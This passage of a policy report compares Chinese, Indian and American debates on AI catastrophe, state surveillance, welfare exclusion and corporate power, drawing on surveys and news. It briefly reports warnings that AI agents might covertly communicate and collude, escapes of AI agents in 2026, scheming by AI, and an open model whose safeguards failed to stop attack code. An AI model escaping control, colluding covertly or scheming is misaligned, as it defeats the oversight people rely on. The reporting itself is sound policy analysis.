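Other Chinese experts expect the danger to be distant or to come from a different kind of AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has long argued that large language models are the wrong route to general intelligence. In an earlier survey by Zeng's centre, 76% of Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields thought that "strong AI", which includes human-level AI, was achievable, but most didn't expect it before 2050. Experts elsewhere disagree about the same questions, so Chinese scientists don't seem to hold a distinctly national position on catastrophe.

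It is also unclear how much the government listens to its scientists. Geopolitechs says that many academic debates seem to have little effect on policy. That is probably true of binding law, but some of the experts behind Framework 2.0 came from leading laboratories and universities, and the framework's warnings about loss of control are close to those from the Beijing meeting.

### What students at two leading universities fear

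A month after scientists agreed on their red lines in Beijing, most students surveyed at the city's two best universities didn't see AI as a threat to humanity. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students on 18–20 April 2024, about half from Tsinghua University and half from Peking University. They recruited through "Treehole", an online forum each university restricts to current students. They checked IP addresses to exclude outsiders and blocked repeat answers from the same account.

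About 60% of the respondents were men, which matched the researchers' estimate for the two universities, so they didn't adjust the results. But the respondents were volunteers from two elite universities, and Corvino and Li warn against applying the results to China as a whole.

Much of the survey's wording came from American polls. The table compares the answers, but the American polls covered adults of all ages, were conducted a year or more earlier, and in some cases used slightly different questions.

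| Subject | Chinese students, April 2024 | American adults, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agreed | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| The government should regulate AI | 85.3% agreed | 55–82% in favour, depending on the poll |
| Pause large-scale AI for at least six months | 35% agreed | 51–61% in favour |
| Effects of AI on their daily life | 49% worried little or not at all | 72% worried little or not at all |
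| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agreed | 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |

The students were much more optimistic than Americans about AI's overall effect, but no less worried about their own lives. About 31% of them reported being worried in daily life, compared with at most 28% of Americans.

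The gap over the threat to humanity may be smaller than it looks. The survey asked students how much they worried that AI might one day endanger humanity, but reported their answers as agreement and disagreement, while the American poll asked how likely extinction was. A student who thought a disaster was possible but didn't worry about it could reasonably have disagreed. Still, 64% of the students disagreed, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

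The students also ranked the most likely causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last when asked a nearly identical question in 2023, so this result is weak evidence of a distinctly Chinese view.

When the students ranked the risks of AI, 26.6% put "surveillance or loss of privacy" first, more than chose any other risk. Existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, followed by misinformation and wealth inequality. When Corvino and Li counted every position in the rankings, surveillance stayed first, but misinformation moved ahead of existential risk.

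The students could rank existential risk second among AI's risks and still rank AI last among causes of extinction, because the two rankings compare different things. A student may well think nuclear war is more likely than AI to end humanity, and still consider extinction worse than anything else AI might do.

Students at Tsinghua said they were more familiar with AI than students at Peking University did, but they were less likely to think it would surpass human intelligence. This is some evidence that knowing more about AI doesn't always make people more worried about losing control of it.

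The students' views on cooperation are closer to the scientists' views. Most students (60.7%) disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", while 25.7% agreed.

### What censorship does to the evidence

Respondents in China may give the answers they think the authorities want, and Corvino and Li say this was hard to control for. The researchers promised anonymity but collected WeChat IDs to pay respondents, and a WeChat account is normally linked to a phone number registered in its owner's name. A cautious student might have assumed someone could trace the answers.

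Readers of the survey raised the same worry. The researchers replied that they had needed no official approval and that nobody had given them trouble. They said students had seemed relaxed, even amused, about taking part, because private surveys are so unusual in China. They admitted that this was only an impression, and nervous students may not have taken part.

Fear would affect some answers more than others. Corvino and Li considered the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States political, and the students' answers to both matched the government's preferences. One reader asked how many Chinese respondents would say that the government should regulate anything at all, and the researchers knew of no survey that had asked this. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether the 85.3% reflects a particular wish to restrain AI or a habit of approving of government authority.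 But regulation was also popular in the American polls, so fear needn't explain most of the result.

The students may also have overstated their optimism because the government promotes AI, as Chinese respondents may have done in Gallup's survey. But the students had little reason to hide a fear of extinction, since Chinese officials had signed the Bletchley declaration on catastrophic risks a few months earlier. Their low concern about AI ending humanity is therefore probably more sincere than their support for regulation.

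Surveillance is the most sensitive answer on the list, so students who censored themselves would have chosen it less often than they wanted to. Self-censorship therefore probably doesn't explain why it ranked first, and the true figure could be higher. However, the question didn't say who was doing the watching, so a student could have been thinking of the police, a shopping app or criminals who buy stolen data. That vagueness may have made the answer safer to give, but it also means the result doesn't prove that students oppose state surveillance.

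A list experiment could give a better answer. Researchers would show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I worry about the government using AI to watch people". Everyone would report only how many statements they agreed with. If the first group agreed with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference would imply that about 40% worry about government surveillance, without revealing which respondents do.

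Censorship limits what people in China read and discuss, so it can affect their answers even in anonymous surveys. Someone who has rarely seen an argument against police cameras may sincerely not think of them when asked about AI risks. French people hear such arguments from senators, judges and campaigners. This alone could explain a difference between China and France in which risks people name unprompted.

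Censorship also distorts comparisons between worry about power and worry about catastrophe in Chinese texts. An academic can safely write that AI might escape human control, or that America is abusing its control of chips, because the government says both. It is far more dangerous to write that the Communist Party might use AI to make its rule permanent. Chinese publications will therefore overstate how much people in China worry about catastrophe and foreign power compared with how much they worry about their own state's power.

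### The dialogue with the United States

In 2026, AI risk became a regular subject of talks between Beijing and Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the two governments held a "first dialogue" on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States. Officials had already discussed AI in 2024, but this was the first dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the discussion, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026).

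Later that month Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments disagree even on what to call the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry continued to call it a dialogue on AI.

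Bessent gave a fuller account of the plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Framework 2.0 recommends similar measures within China, so Chinese officials could take part without adopting a foreign idea of safety.

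Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The next day Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Without a text, neither side has defined which decisions the agreement covers or how much human involvement it requires. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

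Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This goes further than Bessent's exchange of testing methods, because governments would have to agree on obligations for their companies. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, so such an agreement seems unlikely soon. United Daily News reported that the next round of talks would take place on 27 November.

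The dispute over foreign control of technology could also hinder the AI dialogue. The American restrictions on remote access to chips came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, He and Bessent are responsible for both. That may make it easier to bargain over safety and chips together, but a breakdown over chips could also stop the safety talks.

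## Why does the Indian debate stress access, dependence and exclusion?

Indian officials and their critics both worry about who holds power over AI, but they focus on different institutions. The government worries that a few foreign companies own the chips, data and models India needs. Digital rights groups worry more about how India's own police and welfare departments use AI, often with software from private suppliers. The government discusses loss of control in its main policy document, but its best-known critics say little about it.

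### What the government counts as a risk

India has no general AI law. The fullest statement of its policy is *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which a committee drafted for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The committee thought existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and crime already cover many of AI's risks. One of the guidelines' seven principles, "innovation over restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution when other things are equal. Amlan Mohanty, the guidelines' lead writer, told DW that India prefers self-regulation to the EU's strict rules because it gives developers more freedom.

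The guidelines sort AI's risks into malicious use, bias and discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. They describe loss of control as something that "could disrupt public order and safety", which is much milder than the Chinese framework's warning about AI that seizes control from humans. None of the six categories mentions human extinction or biological weapons.

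The committee still proposed remedies for loss of control. It wanted people to be able to review and override AI at critical points, and it recommended circuit breakers and automatic limits where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading. It also warned that AI agents might communicate covertly and work together in ways that cause "disruptive loss of control". The escapes of AI agents in summer 2026 made this warning less speculative than it may have seemed in November 2025.

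The committee's approach to evidence makes it hard for such warnings to influence policy. It wants India to assess risks using "empirical evidence of harm", partly from a national database of AI incidents, and it tells regulators to give priority to "real and present harm". The database could record a bank's software wrongly refusing loans to a thousand people, but not a disaster that has never happened. The committee also recommended scenario planning, which could partly fill this gap. Starting with documented harms is still reasonable for a government with few specialist regulators.

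Official publicity stresses exclusion even more. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) summarised the guidelines and gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as its examples of risk. Young Indians in an online poll called AI's dangers "very serious" as often as young Americans did, so the official emphasis needn't mean that the public is calm about AI.

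### Access as a remedy

In his foreword to the guidelines, S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, complained that computing power, data and models are in the hands of "a few global players". The government's response is the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to expand access to all three. By August 2025 it was offering start-ups, researchers and developers subsidised access to more than 38,000 GPUs, the processors used to train and run AI. It was also building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications".

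In its first phase, the mission chose four start-ups to develop Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers can adapt. The mission covers up to a quarter of their computing costs, and the start-ups must raise the rest themselves. It therefore reduces India's dependence on foreign models only if private investors also fund Indian ones.

The committee also regards access as part of safety. Developers need data that represents Indians to check whether a model treats them fairly, and computing power to test safeguards for a population of India's size. The same argument applies to catastrophic risks, because a country that can't test a foreign model has to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do.

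The committee treats market concentration mainly as a threat to supply. It lists concentration, along with geopolitical instability, as a possible cause of "disruptions in the AI value chain". The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models in June 2026 caused such a disruption.

The Competition Commission of India's October 2025 market study of AI raised concerns that control of data and computing power could keep newcomers out, and that pricing algorithms could help companies collude. The guidelines propose giving the commission a seat on a new AI Governance Group, which would coordinate policy across ministries.

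### The New Delhi summit

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) starts from the idea that AI fulfils its promise only when all of humanity shares the benefits. One of its seven themes is "democratizing AI resources", which means making them affordable enough for every country to develop and use AI.

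The declaration's section on security supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. The text doesn't mention loss of control, catastrophe or surveillance. This was a clear change of emphasis from the Bletchley declaration on catastrophic harm, which India signed in 2023, though the Paris summit had already moved in the same direction.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, but both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China and France. In all, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed it, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It was easy to endorse because it describes nearly all its initiatives as voluntary. Even its charter on spreading access to AI is non-binding, so no country has to share computing power.

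The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the India AI Impact Summit "promises little more than spectacle", according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* describes a keyword analysis of the agenda, in which words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout, while "exclusion", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level sessions. The analysis is rough, since a session with "trust" in its title might well have discussed surveillance.

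The summit was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. But Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* says the organisers left civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended.

People did discuss exclusion at smaller events. According to Outlook India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, one panel argued that digital services worsen exclusion when people lack physical and social access to them. IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, asked what political, economic and ecological conditions AI must meet at every stage of its production to be compatible with human rights. It also held a discussion on what "public" means in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data that India's government wants to build AI on.

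### How a data error cost a family its food ration

Officials and critics disagree sharply about digital public infrastructure. The guidelines present systems such as Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, as a cheap way to bring AI to everyone. A report by the Internet Freedom Foundation and *AI-Enabled Hate and Repression as India Hosts AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, both describe opaque state systems that exclude people from essential services. A case from the southern state of Telangana shows how this can happen.

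Telangana uses software called Samagra Vedika to check whether people qualify for welfare. It combines as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The databases often spell the same person's name differently, so the software can't just look for identical entries. Amnesty International (2024) explains that software of this type first discards pairs of records that clearly don't match. It then scores how similar the remaining pairs are and groups the records that seem to belong to the same person. If it accepts weak matches, it will sometimes combine the records of two different people.

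Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024) describes how this happened to the family of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living. Her family was poor enough to qualify for up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. Officials cancelled her food card in 2016 and then took four years to consider her application to renew it.

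Bee's husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The software wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Families with a car don't qualify for the subsidised food, so the software marked the household ineligible, and officials rejected the application in 2021. They could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but Bee says nobody came to see how the family lived. Her husband was ill with mouth cancer at the time and later died.

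With help from a local charity, Bee traced the car's registration number and found its real owner. Officials agreed the software had made a mistake but then told her the family's income was too high, which was also untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting for a new card. The false match explains the rejection in 2021, but it is less clear why she lost her card in 2016, when the state was only piloting the software for food cards.

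Thousands of other families lost food wrongly. In 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck about 1.9 million cancelled cards, and about 492,000 people applied. By July officials had processed 205,734 applications and approved 15,471 (7.5%). We can't assume the same share of all cancellations was wrong, because most people who lost a card didn't apply. Applicants may have had unusually strong cases, and some of the poorest people may not have known they could apply.

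Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in charge of information technology in Telangana, told the investigators that the old checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. Corrupt officials can also take food from the poor, so to know whether the software does less harm, someone would need to compare its errors with those of the officials. But the state refused to release the source code, saying that the supplier, Posidex Technologies, had rights over it. Amnesty International tried to audit the system but couldn't get enough access to finish.

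Bee's case is partly about power because the state and its supplier controlled the evidence, while she had to prove that her husband didn't own a car. A false match doesn't by itself concentrate power. Other states have built similar systems. According to The Reporters' Collective's *AI Series*, a database in Haryana listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions.

### Facial recognition at a protest

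The critics' other main concern is police use of facial recognition. The Internet Freedom Foundation began tracking the technology in 2020 and had recorded more than 120 government contracts by 2024, according to Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026).

The dispute grew in the summer of 2026, when students held a 36-day sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in Delhi, over alleged leaks of exam papers. According to BOOM's *Smile, You're At A Protest*, police brought a van with eight cameras on a mast that compared faces in the crowd with police records. Officers also wore smart glasses that could do the same without a network connection. They took fingerprints from protesters and journalists whom they hadn't arrested and checked the prints against a national database.

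The police told the Supreme Court in August that they had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at the site. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that the police say the system doesn't profile everyone present and covers only people accused of serious offences. BOOM points out that the software had to scan everyone's face to find those 2,873. Both accounts could be true if the police immediately delete scans that match nobody. But according to a petition to the court, reported in Asianet Newsable's *PIL in SC challenges Delhi Police's FRT use at Jantar Mantar protest*, the police have published no rules on storing or deleting the data.

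Whose faces are in the database also matters. The News Minute's *Explained* cites a 2019 newspaper investigation that found a Delhi police dataset of "rabble-rousers and miscreants", compiled partly from footage of protests. If the police still use such a list, attending one protest could get someone flagged at the next.

According to the petition, the police treat a similarity score of 80% as a match. This doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. If the software wrongly matched one person in a hundred, it would flag 200 people by mistake in a crowd of 20,000. The real error rate could be much higher or lower, but the police have not published one.

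India has no law specifically on facial recognition, and the Delhi police rely on an internal order they issued in June 2022. BOOM says the order covers missing children, unclaimed bodies and serious crimes. According to The News Minute, the Home Ministry has described it more broadly, as permission to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that limits on privacy need a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must use the least restrictive means. France has a specific law on police camera software, which forbids facial recognition and excludes demonstrations.

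Tushar Mehta, the government's lawyer, called a separate High Court petition about the filming "luxury litigation". He argued that police routinely record protests and that protesters post their own videos. That is a fair defence of ordinary filming, but when the police match a video to their records, they also learn the person's name.

Rahim (2026), a member of parliament, names the Home Ministry, the police and the private company that built the camera van among the respondents in the Supreme Court petition. The Delhi police work under the Home Ministry. The guidelines' six categories of risk don't include state surveillance, and the guidelines suggest giving the Home Ministry a seat on the AI Governance Group. They also call for partnerships with companies to build law enforcement tools.

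### Whose interests does talk of catastrophe serve?

Some critics think the international focus on catastrophe serves the countries and companies that already lead in AI. *Reframing Impact*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, says that formal commitments at AI summits cover a narrow range of future risks from the most advanced systems and contain much less on present risks to workers, competition and children.

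India has strong reasons to be suspicious of proposals to prevent AI catastrophe. Many would limit how much computing power developers may use, who may buy advanced chips or who may publish a powerful model. If such limits came into force now, American and Chinese companies would keep the models they have already built, and Indian companies would find it harder to catch up. Delaying better models could also harm poorer people more. A villager in Bihar might be waiting for the first medical advice available in her own language, while a Parisian can see a doctor in the meantime.

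Companies can also use safety arguments to disguise commercial aims. BOOM notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied for restrictions on open foreign models, which compete with their own products. Such restrictions would deprive Indian companies, among others, of a cheap alternative.

These arguments are good reasons to distrust some of the remedies, but they don't disprove the danger. About one in six people lives in India. A disaster that affected a tenth of humanity would affect about 140 million Indians if it struck every country equally. An engineered pandemic would probably hit India harder than that, because its cities are crowded and many villages are far from a hospital.

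Indians also have little influence over how American and Chinese companies build their most powerful systems. If one of those systems caused a disaster, India would suffer for decisions made abroad, an extreme form of the dependence its government already fears. India could therefore take catastrophe seriously and still reject remedies that protect the American and Chinese lead. For example, it could ask that limits apply first to the largest developers, and that countries that accept the limits get access to the resulting models and a role in testing them.

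The New Delhi declaration is also some evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. The declaration left out catastrophe, but surveillance and wrongful loss of welfare didn't take its place. Amnesty International complained in *Global/India* (2026) that the summit's focus on sovereignty, innovation and "democratisation" was feeding a race for power and economic growth. At this summit, at least, economic ambition seems to have crowded out both kinds of worry.

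### The safety institute and open models

India's AI Safety Institute, part of the IndiaAI Mission, could become the main official body working on catastrophic risk. Under the guidelines, it would test AI systems, draft standards and advise the government, while other regulators would keep the power to enforce the law. The guidelines mention technical work on reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining AI's decisions and making models forget data. The institute's forecasting would cover online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition.

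None of this tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon or evade its operators. The institute could run such tests as part of its general task of assessing risks if it had the money and staff. The committee also wants the institute to represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes and present India's views there on "scale, diversity and inclusion".

Some Indian specialists work on both catastrophe and exclusion. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines. He has also represented India on the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report, which may help explain why the guidelines discuss loss of control. At the New Delhi summit, the Digital Empowerment Foundation, which works on digital access, led a session on preventing mass exclusion. One of its partners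 was AI Safety Connect, a group concerned with the safety of advanced AI.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI made the choice between access and safety harder in July 2026, when it released its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. In the newsletter that covered the protests, BOOM told Indian readers that K3 cost roughly a third as much to use as one of Anthropic's best models. It also reported that British and American safety institutes had tested K3 on a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps. K3 completed 17 steps, while leading American models averaged 28.5, but its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write code for attacks.

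BOOM warned that anyone who downloads the model can train those safeguards away. A foreign government can't cut off access to a downloaded copy, which protects Indian start-ups but also criminal gangs. The AI Impact Summit declaration recommends open-source AI, "where appropriate", because people can easily copy and adapt it. It doesn't explain how to decide when a model is too dangerous to release this way.

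## How do the two worries compete in the United States?

Between 2023 and 2026, the risk of human extinction from AI became an ordinary subject in American politics. Over the same years, regulators, unions and populists in both parties attacked the power of the companies that build AI. The two sides have often argued about which danger deserves attention. But several prominent Americans now warn about both, and polls suggest that many voters share both worries.

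### How extinction entered politics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that many academics, politicians and philanthropists who don't run AI companies signed it too. The statement didn't propose any law, so an executive could sign it without promising to change anything.

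The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, from the American campaign group the Future of Life Institute, asked for much more. It called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This time the heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign, but the signatories included Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The statement's introduction mentions lost freedoms and economic obsolescence as well as extinction, so some people may have signed mainly because they worry about concentrated power.

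Trump rejected the extinction warnings in September 2026, soon after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. In six posts on one day, he compared the warnings to the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his links with Russia, according to Anews' *I am the hoax buster* (2026). Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reports that he also phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to say that AI's critics were helping China. Vice President JD Vance found it a "bit weird" that AI companies were begging the government to regulate them.

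NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* quotes Trump saying that his administration had stopped AI "people", including Amodei, from doing bad things. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Relying on the president in this way would alarm someone who worries about state power, because it makes everyone's safety depend on one person's judgement.

Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. Trump had called the danger a hoax, but he endorsed precautions against it and left the companies to carry them out. People who fear extinction might welcome this as a start, while those who fear corporate power have reason to see it as self-regulation.

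Two-thirds of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, quoted by Common Dreams, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime.

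Trump's posts don't seem to have made AI safety a simple partisan issue. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic). The two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy. They differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Members of the same party could still disagree sharply on issues where the party averages are similar.

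### The American case against corporate power

Companies that build AI have also long faced criticism in the United States. In its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power*, the AI Now Institute argued that a few companies have an advantage in data and computing power that others can't easily match. It also argued that these companies benefit from talk of a race with China, which makes them look like national assets and regulation look dangerous. Trump's argument to Huang three years later was a fairly clear example of such talk.

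The institute could bring its ideas directly to government because its two directors had advised the Federal Trade Commission under its chair, Lina Khan. In January 2024 the commission, one of the country's two main competition authorities, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships.

A year later, the commission's staff described how such deals work. A cloud company invests billions in an AI developer, which agrees to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. The investor may also receive confidential technical information and some say over the developer's decisions. The staff thought these deals could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other companies to find computing power and skilled people.

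Concern about monopoly has also survived changes of president. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business under Trump in 2020 and won under Joe Biden in 2024. In September 2025 the judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its AI app, Gemini.

American unions have focused on who gains from AI at work. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the resulting contract, studios can't force writers to use AI and must tell them when material they receive was made with it. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The writers were bargaining over who controls the tool and who gets paid, so their worry was about power as well as jobs.

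In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators had different reasons, including child safety and musicians' rights, but almost none wanted to be seen protecting AI companies from the states.

Populists in both parties have gone further. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, warned in an October 2025 report that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. His staff made the estimate with ChatGPT, so it deserves little weight. Sanders proposed a shorter working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines.

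In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI to government testing. The bill appears to address both worries, since its definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers loss of control and scheming by AI as well as a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

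### Were the midterm elections a revolt against AI?

In November 2026 Democrats won control of Congress after a campaign full of attacks on data centres. *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, puts spending on television advertisements that mentioned data centres at more than $380 million. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor in races the Associated Press had called, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

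Some people saw the result as a rejection of corporate power. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) describes voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senator Darlene Graham with advertisements about "Data Center Darline" that presented Graham as more interested in a data centre than in the cost of living. According to Newsweek, Graham had received $4.5 million from the AI industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that political funds backing the industry struggled to turn their spending into victories.

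Voters also opposed data centres for more ordinary reasons. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that Americans opposed having a data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Among opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so respondents could not choose the companies' power as a reason.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a better clue because it draws on two surveys of mostly the same people. Between the spring and summer surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be due to chance. Opposition to data centres therefore probably grew for reasons other than rising fear of AI, such as electricity bills or local campaigns.

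Views of AI and views of data centres are still connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) finds that voters who expected more harm than good from AI opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. In Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says that data centres represent fears of losing work, rising energy prices and "corruption" from "Big Tech oligarchs".

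The issue may also have mattered less than some figures suggest. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote and 33% called them a major factor. But the poll asked about data centres directly, and the Associated Press reported that they weren't among the top issues for most voters. Newsweek rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI enthusiasts, but it didn't compare them with the Republicans who won. If most House Republicans are enthusiasts, most of the losers would be too.

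### What polls of Americans find

Several recent polls of Americans let us compare the two worries, at least roughly. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, offers the most direct comparison. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll cover late September 2026, after the extinction warnings. The table shows their results beside those of the other polls. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

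| Poll | Catastrophe | Power, or trust in those who hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 66% call possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 65% say the same of power concentrating in whoever creates it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | – | 47% say the people leading AI development don't represent their interests; 5% say they do |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | – | 69% expect a negative effect on privacy and data security |
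| Reuters, September 2026 | – | 73% say AI companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies |
| ABC News/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | 33% see a high risk of extinction | 54% see a high risk of greater economic inequality |

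Extinction and concentrated power were almost tied in the survey by Bryson Gillette. Their percentages add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents accepted both reasons, and the overlap is probably much larger. But respondents first read a description of superhuman AI in which critics "warn of extreme risks", and the questions came from a group that wants a ban. All six dangers scored between 61% and 66%, which suggests that many respondents accepted or rejected the whole list.

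The ABC poll separates the dangers better. Extinction came last of the five risks it reports, with 33% calling it a high risk, compared with 73% for hacking and 65% for job losses. Quinnipiac's figure of 73% is much higher, but it includes people who were only somewhat concerned about something that could happen, which is a weaker statement than calling a risk "high". Only 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned, which is close to the ABC figure.

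Inequality also divides the parties more than extinction does. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of greater inequality, a 30-point gap. For extinction, the figures were 40% and 24%, a 16-point gap. Republicans may worry about powerful technology companies without thinking of the problem as inequality, so a question about censorship or monopoly might have produced a smaller gap.

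In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous agents. The first answer covers catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen, as well as concentrated power, so the poll doesn't show which of those two worries is more common.

A spring 2026 survey of fears by Chapman University suggests that many Americans see AI as a political danger. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. "Harming the political process" could mean fake videos or companies buying influence, and the published ranking doesn't compare it with extinction.

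Americans' trust in companies has also fallen. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among people under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Americans seem to want more caution, whichever danger they have in mind. Reuters found that 55% thought slowing AI down would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. It also found that 73% preferred developing AI safely to keeping a lead over other countries.

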